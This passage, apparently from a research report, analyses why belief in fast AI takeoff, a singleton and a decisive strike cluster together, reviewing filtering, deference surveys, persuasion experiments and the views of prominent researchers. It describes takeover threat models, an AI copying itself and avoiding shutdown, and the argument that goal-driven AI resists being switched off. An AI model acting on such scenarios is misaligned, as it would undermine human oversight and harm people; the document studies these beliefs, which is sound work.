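He pointed out that we would also see a surplus of arguments for AI risk if the arguments were correct, since people accept and repeat arguments that are visibly right. He is right, so the possibility of filtering doesn't let anyone infer that AI is safe from the number of people writing that it is dangerous. But if the surplus would appear whether or not the case is true, believers can't use it as evidence either, and the apparent one-sidedness of the debate should count for little.

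Bensinger also argued that both sides have had advocates for a long time. The field of machine learning is much larger than the AI safety community, and he thought people in machine learning had social and financial reasons to argue that their work isn't dangerous. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons for worry as into finding reasons against it, he thought the imbalance would matter far less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because few good arguments would be left to find.

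This reply is only partly convincing. Bensinger himself thought that sceptics had made a shallower effort, the sort people make to win a casual argument or write an opinion piece. He also thought that academics and machine learning researchers had an incentive to ignore the subject. The filter explanation predicts a large group of experts who mostly say nothing. And the thousandth argument is worth less than the tenth only if the same kinds of people are looking for arguments, since an economist who joins late may bring a new kind.

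He replied to the comparison with apologists by saying that effective altruists and rationalists look harder for flaws in their own arguments, and gave the example of a long list he had written of reasons to be less worried. He added that MIRI was founded to speed AI up, and that Peter Thiel, its first big donor, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy. This is decent evidence that MIRI didn't adopt its views for money. But arguments can be filtered without anyone being greedy or dishonest. Even if every author in the field were fair, it would still lack the arguments of sceptics who aren't in it.

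He recommended reading the arguments. After decades of debate, he said, selection usually calls for a few more minutes spent looking for the other side's best points, and doesn't oblige anyone to stay uncertain however strong the case looks. This is his best reply, because a mathematical proof or a good measurement is equally good evidence however many people it failed to persuade. Sempere also worried that he might have made himself unable to learn from other people's arguments. Still, readers can only judge arguments that someone has written. They can also easily misjudge premises about rivals and governments slightly, and Trammell's process selects for such errors.

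### Paying people to disagree

If good objections are missing because nobody has a reason to develop them, prize money might encourage people to do so. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced very large prizes for work that would change its views on AI. The competition ended when FTX collapsed that November.

Open Philanthropy soon promised a replacement. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI, and let people enter anything they had posted since 23 September. In its contest terms, Open Philanthropy (2023) described its prizes, $225,000 in all, as much smaller than the Future Fund's. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on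 one of two questions. The first was how likely people were to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, by a set date. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' answers to the second ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. Most of the winning titles are openly sceptical, such as *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. They argued that investors who expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone within thirty years would save less, so long-term interest rates would be higher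 than they were. The other went to Quintin Pope for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which disputes the use of human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI ability. Yudkowsky's argument for foom relies heavily on human evolution, so Pope's essay directly challenges a premise of the cluster.

These essays show that capable people could still find serious objections, and the one about interest rates is a counterexample to the idea that few objections remained to be found. But the essays don't show that the objections were strong enough to defeat the case. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and the organizers later said that the entries had not changed the judges' views much. A believer can take this as a sign that the case survived a fair test, but a sceptic can answer that the judges had been filtered too, since they worked for a funder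 that already took AI risk seriously.

The contest was also a weak test of the claim by Samotsvety's forecaster that sceptics would need *years* to match the believers' best work. The prize money came to less than $1,700 per entry. That might persuade someone to finish an essay she had already begun, as Open Philanthropy hoped, but it was unlikely to bring back a neuroscientist who had decided five years earlier that the subject was silly. Pope, for example, already did research on AI alignment.

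Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award for what Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded. The tournament gathered other people's forecasts, unlike an essay. Its success makes sense if the filter is real, because organizers who recruit sceptics and pay them to stay can hear from people who would otherwise have left. A stricter test, based on Trammell's argument, would be to choose people at random and have them hear the whole case. Trammell expected that most of them would not be persuaded.

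### Why a filter can select all three beliefs

Filtering on one belief would explain why people in the field agree about foom, but not why they also expect a singleton and a decisive strike. The order of the argument can explain the rest, because the founding texts usually argue for foom first, then a singleton, then a strike. A reader who finds foom absurd stops there. Another accepts foom but thinks rivals will keep up, and stops at the singleton. The readers who reach the end hold all three beliefs. If a survey compares them with people who stopped early or never started, the three beliefs will appear strongly correlated, since someone who never accepted foom will probably also say no when asked about a singleton.

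The order of the steps also protects the later ones from criticism. A military historian might be the best person to say whether a sudden strike on every major state could work, but if she rejects the argument at foom, she will never write about the strike. One commenter on Trammell's argument compared this to email frauds that open with a ridiculous story, which drives away everyone who would have recognized the fraud later. A movement with a weak first step may face *fewer* objections to its later ones, without anyone planning it. If this happened here, critics should have written much more about foom than about the decisive strike, which a researcher could check by counting the critiques of each.

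However, the example with four steps treats the case as a chain in which listeners must accept every step, while many people who worry about AI say there are several separate routes to disaster. If any one of four arguments is enough, and each convinces 30% of listeners independently, 76% will accept at least one. The three beliefs in the cluster are closer to a chain than the general case for danger, but even there some steps can be skipped, as in Kokotajlo's argument for a takeover without foom.

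The filter also can't have been very strict in recent years, since many researchers who doubt a sudden takeoff have stayed in the field. It was probably stricter before 2014, when the field had few jobs and people who accepted only part of the case had little reason to stay. A newcomer today mainly has to believe that AI could be very dangerous. That filter would still produce agreement about the danger, but it would no longer favor people who believe in foom, the singleton and the decisive strike all at once.

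## What surveys and structured debates show about deference and argument

Someone who expects a fast AI takeover can usually give reasons, but she may not know whether she was convinced by the reasons or by the people who gave them. Some researchers have surveyed people about whose opinions they follow, and others have given people the arguments and checked whether their estimates changed. Nearly all of this work concerns when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Hardly anyone has asked about foom, the singleton and the decisive strike separately, so the results are only indirect evidence about why these beliefs come together.

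### Whom forecasters say they follow

By 2022, people in the AI safety community often asked each other for their timelines, meaning their estimates of when very capable AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of those who answered had worked anything out for themselves. If so, people would be treating each other's numbers as independent impressions, when all the community's knowledge might come from the same few people (ten, for example). They would grow too confident from hearing the same opinions repeatedly, and friends would drift towards similar dates for no good reason.

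Some commenters on Clarke's post had seen this happen. Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He talked to a couple of those smart people, who had also heard it from others, and traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions were therefore little more evidence than Hassabis's alone, though his prediction came true about a year later.

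Another commenter, Emrik, described deferring on a belief closer to the fast-takeover cluster. Emrik read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and felt that the argument about unfriendly AI made sense, but mostly deferred to Yudkowsky, who seemed much smarter about these things. Emrik also warned that deference is easy to miss, because a person who hears technical reasons why AI is ten years away may think she is responding to those reasons when she is using them as an excuse to defer.

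*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the three people they deferred to most on timelines. They could name themselves. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, whose report for Open Philanthropy compared computers with brains to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. The results hardly changed when Clarke gave more points for a first choice than for a second or third.

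Some of these people rely on similar assumptions, so Clarke also counted them in groups. One was an Open Philanthropy group of Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report, and another was Yudkowsky and MIRI. Counting by group leaves even fewer sources than the list of names suggests.

People who volunteer for a survey about deference may not be typical, and they may like to think of themselves as independent. One reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view. Their view had come from confusion, some disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up by spending time around a group. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people on the list were deferring to the popular ones. It is also unclear when checking someone's argument becomes having a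 view of one's own. Most of these problems would make deference look rarer than it is.

The survey is fairly good evidence that a few people shaped the community's timelines, but much weaker evidence about the cluster. Deference can produce the cluster only if people follow someone who holds all three beliefs. Christiano, who was in the same range as Yudkowsky on the list, is a well-known advocate of a more gradual takeoff, so people who also followed him on takeoff would not expect foom. By 2022, deference may have made some people more likely to hold all three beliefs and others less likely. It probably favoured the cluster more ten years earlier, when newcomers had fewer authors to choose from, but nobody ran the survey then.

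### An insider's second thoughts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, has since given a more detailed account of his own deference. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. When people asked why, he said it might show what kinds of agents are possible and so help researchers control an AI's values. He now wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics.

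Benson-Tilsen still thinks the longer explanation was true, so an interviewer in 2016 would have heard good reasons for his work and had no way to tell that they hadn't led him to it. He believes the whole field made the same mistake, following Yudkowsky into technical research and putting too little effort into persuading people not to build dangerous AI. He accepts that nobody can be an expert on every question, so he wants people to say openly when they are deferring. A critic could then answer the one person who holds the opinion instead of a vague consensus.

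Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky online for many years, replied that the mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had written against them. He asked why others hadn't read Yudkowsky as one writer among many and formed their own judgement, and whether the reason was their youth, human nature, or being paid by an organization Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen agreed about youth and human nature but not about money. He said being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

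Dai and Benson-Tilsen misunderstood each other for much of the exchange, which ended badly, but they agreed that people had deferred to Yudkowsky too much. Benson-Tilsen's admission is stronger evidence than Garfinkel's impression of how readers reacted to one essay, because Benson-Tilsen was describing himself and had nothing obvious to gain. It shows that even a mathematically able insider could follow Yudkowsky without noticing how much. But they were discussing what researchers should work on, and a person can adopt someone else's research agenda and still reach their own conclusions about how an AI takeover would go. Dai also had access to the same writing and didn't defer in the same way, which limits how much a shared source can explain.

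### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

Surveys of people outside this community show what experts believe when most of them haven't read the founding texts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics.

Field found that the experts' opinions fell into two loose groups. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. This looks like what we would see if each expert's picture of AI shaped several of their opinions.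 However, the correlations Field used to form the groups were often only a little above 0.25, so many experts must have held some opinions from each group.

The survey also covered *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and try to avoid being stopped. Of the experts, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to think that people can always turn an AI off (−0.30). The pattern was similar for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

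Field suggested that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. That may be so, but the link between knowing the research and worrying more gives almost no reason to prefer one of the three explanations for the cluster, because all three predict it. If the arguments are persuasive, people who have studied them should worry more. If people absorb their beliefs from a community, they will learn its vocabulary and its worries together. And if people who find the case weak stop reading, only those who already take it seriously will learn the technical terms.

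The correlation is also weaker than Field suggests by calling it strong in the conclusion. At −0.23, it means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among the academics. Because this small group knew the vocabulary well and gave such different answers from everyone else, it could produce much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

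Only 37% of the experts knew even a little about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted the main idea without knowing the community's term for it. Some of them may have got the idea from films, but none can have learned it by studying the AI safety literature closely. This slightly favours the shared view explanation, at least for one premise of the decisive strike.

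### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics doubt the case for AI risk because they don't know it well, they should change their minds once they learn it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with *superforecasters*, generalists who have made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The two groups worked together for months and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

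Critics said the participants had not spent enough time on AI, or that nobody had presented the worried side well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked for other AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

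The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks, and each had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Arguments from the other side explain little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after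 humans appeared.

Both groups could summarize each other's reasons well, so simple unfamiliarity can't explain the disagreement. This counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from not knowing the research, although the 11 people the organizers chose for their scepticism may be harder to persuade than most. The result fits the filter explanation somewhat better. People with these doubts would normally have stopped reading, but these participants still had them after the institute paid them to continue for another 80 hours.

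Nearly everyone in both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics thus seemed to accept that AI would become very capable but doubt that its capability would soon give it power. The claim they doubted is the weakest of the five in the unified view of intelligence.

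Rosenberg and colleagues traced this partly to different starting points. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted long theoretical arguments, and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The two sides thus disagreed about how much intelligence can do and how fast, which modestly favours the shared view explanation over simple copying. The support is only modest because the organizers had picked people who could explain their positions well, and such people are the least likely to have copied them. The concerned participants had also come largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruist community, so here too people who shared the view largely shared a social circle.

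The central question doesn't match the cluster very well either. The project defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. An AI that took over the world overnight and left a billion people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered an estimate for this kind of reason, moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover. The groups were closer on a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. They were still far apart on the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years at some point before 2100, which the concerned group put at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

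### When peers change their minds

The participants also estimated how their forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues used these answers to calculate what the forecasts would be if those events did not happen. The table gives the median chance of an existential catastrophe in each case.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
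|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| "AI writes AI" | 30% | 21% | 0.21% | 0.10% |

Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for the median member of each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. The concerned participants would cut their estimates by about four-fifths if alignment researchers they respected became less worried. The sceptics would be as worried if other superforecasters became alarmed as they would be if an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

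In a sense, this is deference. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that people would take a change of mind among careful peers as a sign of important new evidence. That would be sensible, but it means these forecasts were all-things-considered beliefs rather than independent impressions. This was true of both groups, so anyone who discounts the concerned group's agreement because its members influence one another should discount the sceptics' agreement too.

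The answers don't support a strong version of the factional mistrust in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. The concerned participants would raise their estimates from 17% to 28% if superforecasters became more worried, although most superforecasters in the project were sceptics. The sceptics would not change their estimates if alignment researchers changed their views, but this is weak evidence of mistrust, because the researchers would presumably become less worried and the sceptics' estimates were already close to zero.

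The last row shows the project's closest question to one about foom. If people infer danger from self-improvement, they should worry more on learning that AI had begun to write AI. Both groups would worry more. The sceptics' estimate would double, and the concerned group's would rise by almost half. The shared view explanation predicts this, but anyone who had learned the standard story about self-improvement would probably answer the same way.

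### What happens when people read the arguments

A debate between people with settled opinions can't show how an argument affects someone who is still undecided. An experiment that randomly assigns what people read comes closer to showing this, because any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

Field included a small experiment in which each expert rated nine statements about AI, read a short text and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts became very slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a comparison between two texts could reliably detect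 only a difference of more than about 0.8 standard deviations. That would be a large effect for a few minutes' reading. The result rules out a dramatic effect, but not a small or moderate one.

A much larger experiment found a small effect. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander assigned about 3,000 readers of his blog to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth dates. Four argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, the control, was about whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports an average rise in concern of half a point on a ten-point scale. The groups that read about AI were significantly more concerned afterward than the control group, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

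Alexander had removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay, so most of the effect can't have come from deference to a known author. Some of it may have come from readers' liking for Alexander, who ran the experiment and wrote one of the essays. One commenter wondered whether the experiment would work for someone less beloved.

Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, and two of these questions resemble parts of the cluster. The average rating for how likely a human-level AI is to become superintelligent *within a year* rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of ten, and the rating for how likely a hostile superintelligence would be to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays emphasized different steps, so readers who reasoned one premise at a time should have changed their minds most about the step their essay defended best.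 Alexander found little sign of this and suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised all their answers together. If so, the beliefs can move together without anyone working out how one leads to another. But the data were too noisy to be sure, and no question covered a singleton.

Readers who already knew the subject fairly well changed their minds about as much as those who knew only a little. If the arguments alone had caused the change, the better-informed readers should have changed less, because people learn less from an argument they have already heard. Part of the change may have come from being reminded of the danger, or from politeness.

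A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced the opposite pattern. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs.

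We'd expect this result if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them, but also if people without a view of their own adopt the speaker's. There was no control group, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and people who disliked the title could stay at home. This self-selection may also explain why familiarity was not significantly related to concern before the talk, unlike in Field's survey. Among people interested enough to spend an evening on AI risk, those who have read a lot about it may not be much more worried than those who haven't.

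Some larger studies examined other questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had less potential to mobilize them than any other theme, well behind jobs and children. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, participants stayed concerned about AI's present harms even after reading dramatic warnings. Neither result shows whether the warnings made anyone expect a takeover.

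*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 ordinary Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling.

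The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, but this may be because people deferred to experts, not because they ignored them. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while the median person in the polls had started at 11%. As one reader pointed out, someone who moved towards the experts would have had to lower her estimate. A commenter on Clarke's post had proposed a cleaner test of deference, in which researchers ask people for an estimate, show them one from an expert or a layperson, and ask again. The same design could show whether people who adopt someone's forecast of foom also adopt that person's forecast of a singleton.

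AI Impacts got its clearest result from polling people with and without counterarguments. The first poll printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. When the counterarguments were removed, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first poll was very small, and the two versions differed in other ways too. But if the pattern is real, people's conclusions depend heavily on whether they see the objections alongside the arguments, and a community that has lost many of its sceptics will tend to show newcomers the arguments without the objections.

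## Whether the beliefs follow the view of intelligence or the membership

Some well-known people have written enough about AI to show roughly where they stand on foom, the singleton and the decisive strike. Their beliefs should depend on what they think about intelligence if the unified view of intelligence produces the cluster, but on whether they belong to the AI safety community if people get the cluster from that community.

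### A member who expects gradual progress

Paul Christiano is about as central to the community as anyone, and respondents to Clarke's survey deferred to him roughly as often as to Yudkowsky. Yet his *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues against a sudden takeoff. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the economy and be almost as useful to an army. The first incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world full of machines nearly as good.

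He also answered Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution. Natural selection had hardly selected the ancestors of chimpanzees for the ability to invent technology, so progress looked sudden once selection began to favour that ability. AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, which leaves less room for a similar jump.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano added that many people in the community strongly disagreed with him and that he felt he didn't really understand their view. This counts a little against the shared view explanation, because if the others had reasoned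 their way to foom from premises he mostly accepted, he should have been able to follow them.

In 2022 Christiano compared his views with Yudkowsky's in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The agreements cover much of the unified view. He expects no strong technological hurdles around the human level. He thinks that if incredibly powerful AIs with the wrong goals were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control. He also sees a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempower people with little opportunity for resistance, which amounts to a decisive strike.

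But he rejects the idea of a threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expects AIs to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it. He thinks that by the time one AI could overpower everybody with nanotechnology, other AIs will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world secretly, and how forcefully governments would respond.

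Christiano accepts that AI's ability can go far beyond the human level and bring power with it, but not that a small advance can set off a huge one. He thinks an AI strike is quite possible, sees a real chance that AI will transform the world within months of first having a large impact on it, and doubts that one system will leave all the others behind. The coup he describes would involve multiple AI systems, which would form a singleton only if they then acted as a single agent. His beliefs differ from Yudkowsky's where his premises do, which membership alone would not predict.

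According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He already thought a sudden coup quite possible in 2022, so he may have changed his mind only about when it could happen, and not about foom.

Another member, Tom Davidson, also distinguishes speed from suddenness. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's forecast that AIs will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that clearly superhuman AIs will follow within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

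### What Karnofsky credits to people

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind looked earlier like good evidence of reasoning, because he publicly criticized the Singularity Institute before he came to agree that AI was a serious risk. His own account of the change, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, makes the example less clear.

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007 and immediately accepted much of it. He agreed that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nobody had a good reason to assume it would share human values. He held back mainly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's work, and he inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. By 2012 he suspected the main one was that an AI might be a tool, like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to you,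 rather than an agent with its own plans.

He was therefore sceptical partly because he deferred to experts whose reasons he had never heard. His scepticism weakened after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. They told him that most of their colleagues either had no interest in the subject or worried about looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have any concrete objection.

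Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, the published criticisms seemed weak, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 led him to abandon what was left of his old view.

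By his account, the central argument hardly changed between 2012 and 2015. The largest change was in what he believed other people knew. This was a reasonable response to a failed prediction rather than copying, but the arguments weren't quite what changed his mind.

Karnofsky changed his mind partly for a technical reason. He learned about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results, and realized that it might make agents easier to build than tools. This bears directly on his old objection.

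Karnofsky also credits other people. As he came to respect the effective altruism community, he grew more inclined to believe its members had thought their arguments through, and the reasoning of the researcher Carl Shulman particularly impressed him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their social circle affects their beliefs, as Benson-Tilsen discovered about himself.

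The change also made Karnofsky more willing to defer. He wrote that he would give more weight to arguments that the relevant effective altruists took seriously, and less to the absence of expert support. Karnofsky (2016) adds in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that a simple, logical argument with a surprising conclusion generally deserves serious attention until somebody finds a flaw. This makes sense for a funder looking for neglected problems, but it works less well if the people most likely to find the flaw have already lost interest and left.

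His account covers whether AIs will have the wrong goals and whether donors should pay for work on the problem. It doesn't cover how fast an AI would improve or whether a single AI would win, so it shows how an influential person came to worry but very little about why beliefs about fast takeover come together.

### Three famous outsiders

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were prominent AI researchers long before they became known for warning about AI. None of them needed a rationalist forum for a career or friends, so they should be better test cases than Karnofsky, provided they hadn't read the same books.

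Russell had asked the question for himself, but he had read some of the community's work and knew its answer before he became a prominent voice on the subject. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded. That was five years before Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute. By the 2010 edition, the book quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Russell also praised *Superintelligence* when it appeared.

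In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares people to gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species, so he accepts that intelligence brings power. He argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. He treats an intelligence explosion as possible but notes that each gain might be harder to get than the last, and his argument doesn't depend on whether an explosion happens. It doesn't require a singleton either, because many machines with badly chosen objectives would also be dangerous.

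Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told interviewers that he used to think AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He changed his mind because he had begun to suspect, from his own research, that computers already had a better way of learning than brains do. Thousands of identical digital networks can each learn something different and then share it by copying their connection strengths, while people have to explain things slowly, in words.

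Hinton reached one of the claims in the unified view, that human ability is not a natural stopping point, by a route that none of the founding texts had taken. But a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom describes an earlier conversation between the two men, in which Hinton said he expected no human-level AI before 2070 and remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He therefore held the premise about power eight years before he raised the alarm, and only the evidence on timing changed. On the question of a singleton, he has warned that several superintelligences might compete for computing power, with the greediest winning.

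Bengio came to his views partly through Russell. He recommended Russell's *Human Compatible* on its cover in 2019, so he knew the argument, but he thought the danger was distant. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or longer to between five and twenty years. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he argued that a machine with human-level ability would soon surpass people because computers have more memory, communicate faster and can easily be copied. He has also proposed a network of independent laboratories that would build AIs to defend people against dangerous ones. That plan makes little sense to someone who thinks the first dangerous AI will win before anybody can respond.

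All three accept much of the unified view, take very rapid progress seriously and fear losing control, but none of them has built his case on a single AI ruling the world. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the whole takeover story. He argues that even human intelligence is specialized, not general, and that being clever doesn't make anyone want to dominate. The three prizewinners had similar careers and saw the same advances in their field, so those things can't explain why LeCun disagrees with the other two.

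### The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Hinton and Bengio wrote about the subject again in September 2026 with twenty co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what will happen as AIs take over more of the work of building AIs. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

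They concentrate on software, which companies can improve much faster than chips. They estimate that once AIs match expert researchers, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on a quantity they call *r*, which compares the growth of this workforce with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

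This resembles foom, though it starts more slowly than in Yudkowsky's most extreme examples. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They say a shortage of computers for experiments could stop the acceleration, as could training runs that take three months no matter how clever the AI is. They conclude only that there is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare for it.

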